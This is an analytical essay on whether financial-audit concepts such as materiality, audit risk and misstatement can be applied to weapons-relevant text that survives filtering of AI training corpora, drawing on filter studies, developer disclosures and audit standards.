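# Materiality and Audit Risk for Hazardous Text Left in AI Training Data

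## How financial audits and training-data filters work

Training-data filtering means removing unwanted text from the data used to train a language model. Some AI developers use it to remove weapons-relevant text, which could help somebody build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon. They hope that a model will not know what it was never trained on. But filters make mistakes, and the largest training corpora now contain more than ten trillion tokens. A token is the unit of text a model reads, on average somewhat shorter than an English word. At that size, even a very good filter can leave behind a good deal of weapons-relevant text, which is called residual hazardous text.

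Financial auditors have long faced a similar problem. They cannot check every transaction of a large company and expect some of the records to be wrong, yet they sign an opinion that outsiders rely on. They have concepts for deciding how much error is too much and for managing the risk of missing it. It is unclear whether those concepts apply to a training corpus. No published standard appears to set an acceptable amount of residual hazardous text, so for now the case for applying them rests on analogy, and Mökander (2023), in *Auditing of AI*, warns that analogies can lead people to carry assumptions uncritically from one domain to another.

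### The order of a financial audit

Mökander uses "audit" broadly to mean an independent examination of an entity that ends in an opinion about it. Modern financial auditing dates from 1844, when Britain's Joint Stock Companies Act required directors to give investors audited financial statements. Investors owned the companies but professional managers ran them, so investors needed a way to hold the managers to account. An outsider with access to the books could check the managers' figures on everyone's behalf.

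An audit starts with management's claims. A retailer that reports a value for its inventory is claiming that the goods exist, that it owns them, and that the value is right. Auditors call these claims assertions and gather evidence on each one separately, because finding goods in a warehouse doesn't establish who owns them.

To judge a claim, an auditor needs criteria, which are stated rules for what a correct claim would look like. For a US public company, these are accounting principles, and the auditor looks to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the markets regulator, for which ones apply. Without such a rule, one accountant could value a retailer's unsold goods at what the retailer paid and another at what customers will pay, and neither would be wrong. Once there is a rule, any difference between the claim and what the rule requires is a misstatement, whether somebody made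 an error or lied.

Many misstatements are too small to matter, so the auditor sets materiality, the level above which misstatements, alone or together, would change the decisions of the people relying on the claim. The auditor considers misstatements together because many small errors in the same direction can add up to a large one. The auditor also works to a lower limit, performance materiality, to leave room for misstatements that the audit does not find.

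The auditor then assesses risk. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) writes the rules for audits of US public companies. Its *AS 1101* covers audit risk, which is the risk that the auditor gives a clean opinion on financial statements that are materially wrong, and divides that risk into components.

- Inherent risk is the susceptibility of a claim to material misstatement before anyone considers the company's controls. Fashion stock that may be worthless next spring carries more of it than tinned food.
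- Control risk is the risk that the company's own controls fail to prevent or correct a material misstatement. A retailer with careless stock counts has a high one.
- Detection risk is the risk that the auditor's procedures miss a material misstatement that exists.

Inherent risk and control risk belong to the company, and the auditor can only assess them. The auditor can lower detection risk by testing more, testing at a better time or choosing better tests. The standard's central rule is that the higher the risk that the statements are materially wrong before the audit, the lower the auditor must push detection risk and the more evidence the tests must produce.

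That testing takes two forms. A test of controls checks whether a control is well designed and whether staff applied it as described. If the retailer requires two employees to sign every stock count, the auditor asks whether two signatures would catch the likely errors, and then looks for the signatures. Under the PCAOB's rules, an auditor needs such evidence to rely on a control and rate control risk below the maximum. In substantive testing, the auditor searches for misstatements directly, by examining items (opening boxes and counting) or by analysing patterns (comparing this year's stock with last year's sales). Auditors usually examine a sample, which creates sampling risk, the risk that the sample misrepresents the whole. They also face nonsampling risk, the risk of error that would remain even if they examined every item, for example because they cannot tell a real diamond from glass.

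Finally, the auditor weighs the misstatements found against materiality and signs an opinion. An ordinary opinion gives reasonable assurance, which means high but not absolute confidence and is a higher level than limited assurance. Reasonable assurance has to cover deliberate deception as well as mistakes. In *The Auditor’s Responsibility for Fraud Detection*, the SEC reminds auditors to maintain professional scepticism throughout the audit and not to start looking only for honest errors.

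In practice, auditors don't always follow these steps in order. According to the PCAOB's *AS 2101*, planning is not a discrete phase, and an auditor who finds something odd in the warehouse may have to reassess the risks. Michael Power also questioned what audits achieve. In *The Audit Society* (1997), which Mökander cites, he called financial auditing a "ritual of verification" whose primary function is to produce comfort. Comfort is worth having if the evidence supports it, but a procedure that can produce comfort without evidence would be a poor one to adopt for weapons safety.

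### How a filter works through a corpus

A corpus is all the text that a developer uses to train a language model. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model learns to predict each token from the ones before it, and it learns facts as well as grammar in the process. Those facts are hard to remove afterwards, which is a major reason to filter the text before training.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration between the non-profit EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, describes the most fully documented filter of this kind. The pretraining corpus was an English-language web collection of 409,935,485 documents and about 500 billion tokens, averaging about 1,200 tokens per document. One person spending a minute on each document, without breaks, would need about 780 years to review them all. A shorter phase, called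 annealing, followed pretraining and used another 50 billion tokens, with a larger share of scientific papers and instructional text.

The researchers built a two-stage filter to remove proxy knowledge about biological threats. Proxy knowledge is related to weapons but isn't itself dangerous, and researchers measure it in place of dangerous knowledge.

The first stage is a keyword blocklist. The researchers had a language model extract technical terms from 15,231 scientific papers that experts had labelled as proxy material, then confirm that each term was relevant to biological risk. They kept a term only if proxy papers accounted for at least 40% of its appearances in their labelled biology papers. That left 6,178 terms. Some are obscure names of viruses and cell lines, but others are as common as "bioinformatics" and "inactivated vaccine", so the list also flags a lot of ordinary biology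 text. A program then searches every document for the terms. Documents with fewer than two of them go into the training data with no further review. In the pretraining corpus, around 375 million documents, or 91.58% of the total, fell into this group.

The remaining 34.5 million or so documents can go to a classifier, a small language model that the researchers trained on 198,184 labelled examples. It scores each chunk of a document from 0 to 1 on how likely it is to be proxy material. If any chunk scores above a chosen threshold, the filter removes the whole document. The two-stage pipeline used under 1% of the computation needed to train the main model, because string searches take little computation and the classifier processes less than a tenth of the corpus.

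The classifier is optional. In their strictest version O'Brien and colleagues left it out and removed every document that the blocklist had flagged.

Two measures describe how well such a filter works: recall, the share of hazardous documents it catches, and precision, the share of flagged documents that are actually hazardous. On labelled test documents, O'Brien and colleagues measured about 98% recall for the blocklist, with precision between 44% and 58%. Low recall leaves hazardous text in the corpus, while low precision removes harmless text, much of it likely to be biology and medicine that a useful model should be trained on.

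The threshold trades precision against recall because the scores of hazardous and harmless documents overlap. Most hazardous documents score high and most harmless ones score low, but an oddly worded hazardous document and a vaccine textbook may both score 0.2. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.1 would remove both, which raises recall but usually lowers precision, since harmless documents are far more numerous at the low end of the scale. In the published settings, the blocklist alone removed 9.36% of documents from the annealing text. Adding the classifier with a threshold of 0.0105 reduced the share removed to 4.96%, and raising the threshold to 0.5 reduced it to 2.02%. The researchers chose the very low threshold of 0.0105 because they preferred to remove too much.

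The classifier scores only the documents that the blocklist flags, so changing its threshold cannot recover a document that the blocklist missed. The recall of the two stages together can therefore be no higher than the recall of the blocklist, and hazardous text that avoids the blocklist's keywords stays in the training data.

Precision depends on how rare the hazardous documents are. A filter that catches 98% of hazardous documents and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones has a precision of about 99% on a test set split evenly between the two kinds. On a corpus where one document in a thousand is hazardous, the same filter has a precision of about 9%, because the harmless documents it flags outnumber the hazardous ones it catches by about ten to one. Recall does not change with rarity, provided that the hazardous documents in the test set resemble those in the corpus.

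Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, describe an experiment at Anthropic in which a classifier scored every document in the corpus, without a keyword stage first. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents, which would change the unit an auditor has to count.

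### What developers disclose

O'Brien and colleagues published their code, data and error rates. Companies that sell or release leading models are much less forthcoming.

OpenAI gave one of the more specific descriptions of its filtering in the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which accompanied two models that anyone can download. The company reports that it filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", by reusing the CBRN filters from the earlier GPT-4o. A companion paper, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), adds that OpenAI also cut the text it drew from several biology datasets by about half. OpenAI's later *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is vaguer. Its data section has one sentence on filtering, and the only purpose it names is reducing personal information.

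Providers also publish summaries of their training data for the EU market, on a standard form. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) puts the text at more than 10 trillion tokens, "curated and filtered for quality and safety", and lists keyword rules and classifiers among the possible tools for removing illegal content. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for Claude Opus 5, gives the same size range and one general sentence on illegal content. Neither company mentions weapons. The form covers illegal material, and a published virology paper is legal. Both companies marked the optional final box, for other information about data processing, as not applicable. They may still run weapons filters, but a reader cannot tell from the form.

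Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* lists "safety filtering" among the processing steps. For a newer model's training data, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) refers readers to the model's predecessor. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Advanced AI* describes the company's protections as starting with "filtering the data the model learns from". Meta withholds the full list of its chemical and biological safeguards from its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), saying that disclosure would weaken them.

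None of these statements about released models includes a recall figure, a precision figure or a count of removed documents. A researcher quoted in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) said companies could certainly filter, "and who knows if they do it". She blamed competition and fear of copyright claims for the companies' secrecy.

Meta's reason has some merit, since a published blocklist would tell people which words to avoid, but it is a weaker reason for withholding an overall error rate. Financial audits exist for much the same situation. A company shows its confidential records to an auditor, and the public sees only the auditor's opinion. This works only if the auditor can see the records. Mökander observes that safety auditors, who rely on the cooperation of the firms they inspect, often struggle to obtain the evidence they need, and he expects intellectual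 property and privacy law to create the same problem for AI auditors.

### An invented corpus

Real figures are scarce, so all the numbers in this example are invented. A developer has a corpus of 1 billion documents averaging 1,000 tokens each, for a total of 1 trillion tokens. Before filtering, 1 million of the documents (one in a thousand) are hazardous. The filter has a recall of 98%.

The filter catches 980,000 hazardous documents and misses 20,000. At average length, the missed documents contain about 20 million tokens, or 0.002% of the original corpus. Suppose the proposed provisional limit is 1,000 missed documents. The developer is over that limit by a factor of twenty and would need a recall of 99.9% to meet it.

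The developer could truthfully announce that it had removed 98% of the hazardous text, or that hazardous text made up only 0.002% of its corpus. A critic could also truthfully say that the model had trained on 20,000 hazardous documents. The count sounds more alarming than the percentages, but none of these figures measures how much the remaining documents could teach a model or what someone could do with the resulting model.

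The example also assumes that the developer knows there were 1 million hazardous documents to start with. No real developer knows that number, so it would have to estimate both the number and the filter's recall, probably from test documents it chose itself. The surviving documents are unmarked among nearly a billion others, about one in every 50,000, and they remain because the filter classified them as harmless. Are 20,000 of them acceptable, and how could anyone outside the company find out whether there were 20,000 or 200,000?

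## What would count as a misstatement in a filtered corpus

An auditor would have to ask what the developer had claimed about the 20,000 surviving documents in the invented corpus before calling them a misstatement. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), is a standard for auditors on claims about things other than past financial results. It keeps financial auditing's idea of a misstatement as a gap between a claim and its criteria, and it counts omissions too.

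A misstatement is an error in what the developer reports about the corpus, so a hazardous document is not a misstatement in itself. If 20,000 hazardous documents remain, a report of about 20,000 is correct, however dangerous the documents are, while a report of no more than 1,000 is wrong by at least 19,000. A clean opinion on the figure of 20,000 would mean only that the figure was right. Readers would still have to decide whether that number of hazardous documents was acceptable.

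### Three claims a developer might make

A developer that announces it has filtered its data could mean any of these:

- The process claim: it ran the filter it describes on all the training data.
- The count claim: no more than a stated amount of hazardous text survives.
- The knowledge claim: the trained model lacks the hazardous knowledge.

The process claim is false if any batch of data skipped the filter, or if staff used a different threshold from the one described. If the developer of the invented corpus adds 50,000 children's stories without filtering them, the process claim becomes false even though the number of hazardous documents hasn't changed. The process claim can also be true while hazardous documents remain, because the developer can run its filter on all billion documents and still miss 20,000 hazardous ones.

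Even the phrase "all the training data" needs to be used carefully. O'Brien and colleagues filtered one model's pretraining text with the blocklist alone and its annealing text with both the blocklist and the classifier. A statement that they had used the two-stage filter would have been true of only about 9% of that model's training tokens.

The count claim is false if more hazardous text survives than the developer stated. A single hazardous document would refute a claim that none survive, but it provides almost no evidence about a claim that no more than 1,000 do. An auditor would have to find 1,001 hazardous documents to refute the second claim by reading, which means reading about 50 million documents if one in every 50,000 is hazardous. In practice, the auditor would have to rely on an estimate.

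The knowledge claim is false if the model can supply the hazardous knowledge, wherever it came from. The model might have learned it from the few documents that the count claim allows, or pieced it together from harmless ones. But a small model might fail to absorb 20,000 rare documents, which would make the knowledge claim true even though the count claim was false. The knowledge claim also needs to say whether it covers information that a user pastes in, because a model can make good use of knowledge it lacks when a user supplies it. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a scientific abstract containing the answer to a question, the models answered well.

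O'Brien and colleagues did not measure how accurately their filters classified the real training data, because labelling enough of it would have been too hard. They argued instead that the filters' recall must have been high enough, since the filtered models scored near chance on tests of proxy knowledge. This argument is sensible for their purpose, which was to make models ignorant, but it is only indirect support for a count of the hazardous text left in the corpus, because a model can do badly on a test about text it did see.

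European law makes a similar distinction between effort and outcome. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) governs audits of very large online platforms and search engines under the Digital Services Act. It requires auditors to adapt their methods depending on whether a company must take certain steps or achieve a certain result. The process claim resembles an obligation to take steps, and the count claim resembles an obligation to achieve a result.

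The European regulation, however, uses "misstatement" to mean an omission, misrepresentation or error in what the company reports or provides to the auditor, or in the testing environment it sets up for the auditor. If a similar law limited hazardous text in training data, 20,000 surviving documents would be a breach of the law, and a false recall figure given to the auditor would be a misstatement. It would also be a misstatement if the developer let the auditor test a copy of the filter with a stricter threshold than the one used in training. A comparison with public claims could miss this if the developer had published nothing about its threshold. The regulation doesn't apply to training corpora, but an auditor of one would have good reason to look for both kinds of error.

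### Testing a definition of "weapons-relevant"

Nobody can check the count claim without criteria for which documents to count. The IAASB requires such criteria to be relevant to the decisions of the people relying on the report, complete enough not to omit factors that would affect those decisions, reliable, neutral and understandable. Criteria are reliable if different auditors ("similarly qualified practitioners", in the words of the accountants' professional body ICAEW) would get reasonably consistent results. If the criteria fall short and nobody can fix them, the auditor normally has to turn down the engagement. Subject matter that nobody can measure consistently is unsuitable for limited assurance as well as reasonable assurance.

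Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024) apply the same idea to AI in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*. They want standardised, public audit criteria, each a verifiable condition on which an auditor can form an unambiguous opinion.

The everyday definition of weapons-relevant text is text that could help somebody build a CBRN weapon. This is easy to understand and concerns what readers care about, but it doesn't specify how much help counts, or help to whom. Even a school chemistry book could help somebody a little, so two auditors could apply the definition in good faith and get very different totals. It looks like one of the "vague descriptions of expectations" that the IAASB says are not suitable criteria.

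A list of agents would be more reliable, because most people could check whether a document names one. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues*, the US Federal Select Agent Program has enforceable penalties but covers only certain biological agents and toxins. Using its list would flag much harmless medical text and miss any dangerous method that works regardless of the agent, so the list would be neither complete nor very relevant.

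Proxy material, such as virology papers, has a similar weakness. It may be the right thing to filter in an experiment, but the number of papers left after filtering doesn't measure how much help with weapons remains in the corpus.

The neutrality of a definition depends a good deal on who writes it. A developer could define hazardous text as whatever its own filter flags. Every auditor would then count zero hazardous documents in the filtered corpus, because the filter removed everything it flagged. The IAASB rules out purpose-built criteria that mislead the people relying on them, and this definition would clearly mislead them. Subtler bias is harder to object to. O'Brien and colleagues instructed the language model that labelled some of their documents to treat borderline text as proxy material, and to lean the same way on technical text about COVID. That caution is reasonable in a filter,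 but the same rule would raise the count of hazardous documents left in the corpus, and a company with a limit to meet would be tempted to write the opposite instruction. The EU's platform rules have auditors base their criteria on the company's own benchmarks, although auditors can comment on those benchmarks in their conclusions.

Readers also need access to the definition, but a detailed description of dangerous text is itself somewhat dangerous. Even O'Brien and colleagues redacted the categories that defined their target. The IAASB allows criteria that only the intended users can see, provided the report alerts readers to this. That might work for a report to a regulator, but it works badly for a public safety claim because the intended users are everyone. A developer could publish broad categories and show the details only to vetted auditors, but the public would then have to trust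 the auditors about the definition as well as the count.

Under the IAASB's approach, if suitable criteria exist for only one aspect of a subject, an auditor can report on that aspect alone and make clear that the report does not cover the rest. The process claim that the filter ran on every file may already qualify, since it can be checked without defining a weapon.

### Published grading schemes

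Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, come closest to a definition written with training data in mind. Working mainly at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, they sorted biological content into three sets:

- Catastrophe Avoidance is a very narrow set of the most dangerous topics, such as how to get around the screening of DNA orders. They recommend excluding it from training data.
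- Biomedical DURC (dual-use research of concern) contains material with notable potential for misuse that legitimate scientists need. They would give it to verified users.
- Related Biology contains harmless biology, including general or commonly known information about risky topics. They want models always to answer questions about it.

Fifteen experts with doctorates wrote 542 test prompts across the three sets, and each prompt needed consensus approval after three rounds of review. The prompts test whether models refuse dangerous questions, so anyone grading documents would need to adapt the scheme first. Marshall and colleagues describe the boundary of high-risk knowledge as "currently a gradient, not a solid line". Consensus on purpose-written prompts doesn't show that experts would agree about web documents, many of which fall along that gradient.

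In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) propose five Biosecurity Data Levels, from BDL-0 to BDL-4. They grade each type of data by how much they expect it to contribute to dangerous capabilities in an AI model trained on it. BDL-0 holds the vast majority of biological data and carries no restrictions, while BDL-4 holds data on what makes potential pandemic viruses more dangerous. Grading by expected effect addresses the harm directly, but the levels cover laboratory and sequence data for specialised biology models, whereas most of a language model's corpus is prose.

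Bloomfield and colleagues call their examples preliminary and want later technical documents to turn the levels into "objective, readily applicable classifications", which an auditor would need. They also recommend lifting the restrictions on data about a pathogen while it is causing a major outbreak. Under that rule, a document could count as hazardous in March and be unrestricted in April, so an auditor would have to state the date of the criteria used.

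### How often labellers agree

Published agreement figures for graded hazard labels are scarce, and the most relevant ones come from cybersecurity. In *CyberDualEval* (2026), three annotators graded the dual-use risk of 430 items. Any two of them chose the same band 52.5% of the time and came within one band of each other 86.8% of the time. The quadratic-weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.65 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The annotators shared a rough sense of what was risky but often drew the lines between bands in different places, so a count of documents above a line depends on where people draw it.

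Annotators can agree more often when the question is simpler. For *SalamahBench* (2026), an Arabic safety benchmark, two annotators judged whether each of 500 prompts was harmful, yes or no, and agreed on 94.4% of them, with a kappa of 0.82. The paper advises caution in comparing kappas between yes-or-no questions and questions with many categories. Prompts that ask for something harmful are probably also easier to judge than technical papers that might help somebody do harm.

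A high rate of agreement can mislead when the thing being labelled is rare. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), raw agreement on whether a social media post was a scam exceeded 97%, but the average kappa was only 0.25. Suppose two experts read 10,000 documents and each flags 100 as hazardous, but only 26 documents are on both lists. They agree on those 26 and on the 9,826 that neither flagged, or 98.5% of the total. The agreement expected by chance is 0.01 × 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.99, or 98.02%, so kappa is (0.9852 − 0.9802) / (1 − 0.9802), or about 0.25. Of the 174 documents that at least one expert flagged, both flagged only 15%.

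The problem gets worse in a large corpus. Suppose two experts agree about every clearly hazardous document in the invented corpus, but one also flags one in every 100,000 of the other documents. There are nearly a billion of these, so the experts' totals differ by about 10,000 documents, ten times the provisional limit.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes one way to handle disagreement between experts who assess weapons risks. Two technical and two operational experts independently scored each attack plan. If their scores differed by at least 3 points on an 11-point scale, or their likelihood estimates by at least 30%, another expert adjudicated. Auditors of a corpus could use the same procedure and publish how often they needed the adjudicator, which would give readers some idea of how reliable the count was.

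### Documents, tokens, passages or facts

Even with a perfect definition of hazardous text, the total depends on the unit used to count it. The table applies four units to some awkward cases. The numbers are invented. Each hazardous passage is 200 tokens long and contains three hazardous facts.

| Case | Documents | Tokens | Passages | Distinct facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One text with a hazardous passage, copied 1,000 times | 1,000 | 200,000 | 1,000 | 3 |
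| A 10,000-token textbook chapter with one hazardous passage | 1 | 200 | 1 | 3 |
| A text with a hazardous passage, and its translation | 2 | 400 | 2 | 3 |
| Ten harmless fragments that reveal a hazardous fact together | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| An 800-token news account of a past attack, with no usable detail | 0 or 1 | 0 or 800 | 0 or 1 | 0 |

The copied text would use up the whole provisional limit of 1,000 documents while containing no more information than a single copy. Removing duplicates first, as O'Brien and colleagues did with their web collection, would reduce the count to one. Deduplication probably wouldn't catch the translation, and a filter might not either. O'Brien and colleagues trained their classifier only on English text, and they suspect this made it wrongly flag harmless translation exercises.

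The textbook chapter shows a weakness in counting documents. A book can enter a corpus as one file or thirty, depending on how it was collected, so a developer could lower the count by joining files. Counting tokens avoids this, but someone then has to decide where the hazardous passage begins and ends. If the whole chapter counts, the total is 10,000 tokens instead of 200.

Only the count of facts includes the ten fragments, and an auditor would need to know the hazardous fact already to notice that they add up to it. Financial auditors face a milder form of this problem. The UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), recognises in its *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 450 (Revised June 2016)* (2025) that auditors cannot add up qualitative misstatements as they can amounts of money, but it still requires them to consider such misstatements together.

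The news account raises a problem of definition more than of units. It counts under a rule based on topic but not under one based on usefulness. Marshall and colleagues would presumably put it in Related Biology. Filters based on vocabulary tend to err towards topic. For example, the one O'Brien and colleagues built removed a report on oil prices during the pandemic and an encyclopedia page about a basketball tournament that COVID had cut short.

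Counting distinct hazardous facts would come closest to measuring what people fear, but labellers would have to agree on what is hazardous and on where one fact ends and the next begins. Counting documents is cruder but more practical, because most filters keep or remove whole documents and an auditor can draw a random sample of them. For a first audit, a count of documents seems the better choice, as long as the developer sets fixed rules for splitting files into documents and reports the count both with and without duplicates.

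### Factual, judgmental and projected misstatements

The FRC's standard separates misstatements by how the auditor comes to believe in them.

Factual misstatements are those about which there is no doubt. ACCA's *Evaluation of misstatements*, a guide from another accountants' professional body, gives the example of a listed company that leaves out its earnings per share, which accounting rules require it to disclose. In a corpus, the clearest examples would concern the process claim. If the developer claims to have filtered everything but its logs show that one batch never went through the filter, the claim is false however "hazardous" is defined.

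Judgmental misstatements arise when management makes a judgment that the auditor considers unreasonable or inappropriate. If a developer classified a detailed weapons manual as history, an auditor could call that a misstatement, but only if they found the classification unreasonable rather than merely disagreeing with it. If qualified people agree on a document's band only about half the time, many of the developer's convenient labels will fall within the range of reasonable opinion. A vague definition therefore protects the developer by reducing the number of labels an auditor can call misstatements.

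Projected misstatements are the auditor's best estimate of the misstatements in a whole population, based on the errors in a sample. The count claim would depend mostly on this estimate. Suppose an auditor draws 100,000 random documents from the filtered version of the invented corpus and finds two hazardous ones. The filtered corpus has nearly a billion documents, so the auditor would project about 20,000 hazardous ones in total.

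The FRC warns in its standard that a misstatement may not be an isolated occurrence, for example if it came from a breakdown in the company's controls. If the two documents got through because they used slang instead of the blocklist's technical terms, the auditor should expect more like them and search for them. If a second expert judges one of the two harmless, the estimate drops to 10,000.

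## Materiality: deciding how much surviving text is too much

An auditor who projects that 20,000 hazardous documents remain in the invented corpus still has to decide whether that is too many. Financial auditors face a similar decision, and they ask who relies on the accounts and how large an error must be to matter to those people. US courts and regulators have spent fifty years working out when an error matters.

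### The reasonable investor

The leading US decision is the Supreme Court's *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976). National Industries had bought 34% of TSC and wanted to acquire all of TSC's assets in exchange for National securities. The two companies sent TSC's shareholders a joint statement recommending the deal. Northway, a TSC shareholder, sued because the statement left out facts about National's influence over TSC and about the deal's terms.

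A lower court had treated a fact as material if a reasonable shareholder "might" consider it important. The Supreme Court thought this standard was too low, because managers afraid of lawsuits would bury shareholders in "an avalanche of trivial information". It held instead that a missing fact is material if a reasonable shareholder would be substantially likely to consider it important when voting. The fact need not change the vote, but it must carry real weight in the shareholder's thinking or, as the Court also put it, significantly alter the "total mix" of available information.

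The case shows how a fact's importance depends on the total mix of information the reader has. The statement didn't mention that National's president chaired TSC's board, but it did disclose National's 34% stake and the five National nominees among TSC's ten directors. Given those disclosures, the Court would not call the missing title obviously important. The Court added that the statement would have been materially misleading if it had left out the stake and the nominees.

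Many accountants preferred a simpler test, which treated an error of less than 5% as immaterial unless something egregious had happened. The SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999) accepted 5% as a first step but said that relying on it alone had no basis in law or the accounting literature. A 4% error could hide a company's failure to meet analysts' forecasts or the terms of a loan. The bulletin also warned against letting errors cancel out. If a company materially overstates its revenue and overstates its expenses by the same amount, its profit is correct but its accounts are still misleading.

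Experts saw no need to change the bulletin 25 years after its release, according to Thomson Reuters' *No need to change SEC guidance on materiality* (2024).

### Setting a limit and then lowering it

Auditors still need a number to plan with. The PCAOB's *Auditing Standard No. 11* (2010), since renumbered AS 2105, requires them to express materiality for the accounts as a whole as "a specified amount". They usually start with a percentage of a base figure. The FRC's *ISA (UK) 320 (Revised June 2016)* (2025) gives as examples 5% of pre-tax profit for a manufacturer and 1% of revenue or expenses for a non-profit organisation, and allows higher or lower percentages where appropriate.

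A hypothetical furniture maker reports a pre-tax profit of £600,000. Five percent of that is £30,000. But the company's bank can demand early repayment of a loan if profit falls below £580,000. An overstatement of £25,000 would hide a breach of the loan terms, so the auditor lowers the overall limit to £20,000. The auditor also sets a separate limit of £2,000 for directors' pay. Both the US and UK standards require a lower limit for any item where smaller errors would influence readers, and the FRC lists directors' pay as a possible example.

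The auditor then sets performance materiality, the working limit for the tests. Ciferi, an online guide to auditing, puts it at 50–75% of the overall limit. At 70% of £20,000, it is £14,000. Auditors need this margin because smaller errors can add up. Suppose the company has overvalued its stock by £12,000 and forgotten an unpaid bill of £11,000. Each error is below £20,000, but together they overstate profit by £23,000 and hide the breach. An auditor who looked only for single errors above £20,000 could miss both.

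The right margin depends on how many undetected errors the auditor expects. Poor controls or a bad record in earlier audits justify a wider one. The FRC's *Audit Quality Thematic Review* (2017) reports that three of the eight audit firms the regulator visited had begun encouraging a lower working limit in the first year with a new client. For the invented corpus, setting the working limit at 70% of the provisional limit of 1,000 documents would give 700. An auditor might prefer 500, since any audit of this kind would be a first, but a lower limit means reading more documents.

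Auditors are supposed to use their judgment in setting materiality, but they tend to fall into habits. In 2013 the FRC reviewed the six largest UK firms and found that in most of the audits it examined, the auditors had set the highest limit their firm's guidance permitted, whatever the risks (IAS Plus, *FRC publishes thematic review of auditors' materiality judgements*, 2013). The regulator's *Determining materiality for small and medium-sized entities (SMEs)* (2026) summarises discussions among practitioners, many of whom thought that the percentage ranges in the 2017 review had become a standard. They thought auditors lacked the confidence to depart from it, partly because they feared criticism from inspectors.

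That is a reason to be careful with the figure of 1,000 documents, which is invented. No evidence supports it over 100 or 10,000. If a regulator published a similar number as an illustration, auditors might well treat it as a rule within a few years.

### Materiality without money

Auditors already apply materiality to things other than money. Under the EU's 2018 rules for verifying emissions reports in its carbon market, the materiality level is 5% of a site's reported emissions, or 2% for the largest emitters. This percentage limits only the error in the report. Lawmakers separately limit total emissions by capping the number of allowances.

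The same two decisions arise for a corpus, and the provisional limit of 1,000 documents could serve in either. If the developer claims that no more than 1,000 hazardous documents remain, the limit works like the cap on emissions, and the auditor still has to decide whether a true figure of 1,010 would make the claim materially wrong. If the developer claims to have removed all the hazardous text, every surviving document is a misstatement, and 1,000 can be the materiality level. In both cases, somebody has to decide how much surviving text is tolerable, and auditors' training doesn't equip them to decide that alone.

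Carbon dioxide is also easier to add up than hazardous text, because a tonne has the same effect on the climate wherever it is emitted, while two hazardous documents can differ greatly in what they would enable someone to do.

The EU's rules for auditing online platforms are closer in subject but less helpful for setting a numerical threshold. The European Commission defines the materiality threshold as the point beyond which deviations or misstatements, individually or together, "would reasonably affect the audit findings, conclusions and opinions". This definition gives no figure and leaves out the reader of the audit report. It is also close to circular, because an error is material if it would change the auditor's conclusion, but the auditor needs a threshold to reach a conclusion.

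Sustainability reporting offers a more useful idea. Under the EU's standards, a topic can be material because it affects a company's finances or because the company affects people or the environment. This test determines which topics a company must report on, not how large an error is tolerable. Still, it is a precedent for considering the interests of people who own no shares, including those whom weapons-relevant text endangers.

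### Replacing the investor

To carry materiality over to a corpus, one has to accept four premises:

1. Identifiable people rely on the developer's claim.
2. Those people have a decision to make.
3. Some amount of surviving hazardous text would affect the decision.
4. Somebody can state that amount before the audit.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes outside audits of the leading AI companies. Altiorem's summary of the paper lists users, investors, insurers and policymakers among those who need to know whether safeguards exist. Lam and colleagues add affected communities and the general public.

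These groups want different things, and the group with the most to lose is the least likely to read an audit report. The FRC's standard lets an auditor assume that readers know something about business and will study the accounts with reasonable diligence. Few members of the public could study a recall figure that way. But auditors consider the common needs of readers as a group, not the needs of each reader, and in audits of public bodies the main readers are often legislators and regulators. A regulator could likewise read a corpus audit on the public's behalf. Auditors could also ask readers how much error they would tolerate, as practitioners in the FRC's 2026 discussions suggested for small companies whose accounts have only a few readers.

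Having a stake is different from having a decision. A shareholder votes or sells, but someone living downwind of an attack chooses nothing. The candidates with real decisions are these:

- A regulator might decide whether to permit or investigate a model's release, if the law gives it that power.
- An insurer decides whether to cover the developer and at what price. But its losses stop at the policy limit, so it has little reason to care whether an attack kills a hundred people or a million.
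- A customer might build a product on the model and publish the result for anyone to download. This is the closest match to the TSC shareholders, since the customer makes one choice on a known date and can't take it back. But the customer will think mainly about its own liability.

The regulator looks like the best substitute, because its job is to weigh harm to people who have no say. But a regulator with no power over releases would be a weak substitute, because no decision would depend on the audit. Lam and colleagues similarly argue that an audit needs a definite outcome, such as a pass or a fail, so that people can act on it.

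The premise about amounts is the most doubtful of the four. A regulator deciding on a release presumably cares what the model can do. If the regulator already has good tests of the finished model, a count of the remaining hazardous documents may add as little to the total mix of information as the chairman's title did in the TSC case. Also, nobody has established how a model's usefulness to an attacker rises with the number of hazardous documents in its training data, so a regulator told that 20,000 remained would not know how worried to be.

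One reply is that under the Supreme Court's test, a fact need only carry weight to be material. An increase from 20,000 surviving documents to 200,000 would surely carry weight, if only as a sign that the filter had failed. Another is that tests of a model can miss knowledge that a determined user would later draw out, which makes independent evidence about the data more valuable. These replies support the premise for large differences, but they do little to show that a regulator would react differently to 900 documents than to 1,100.

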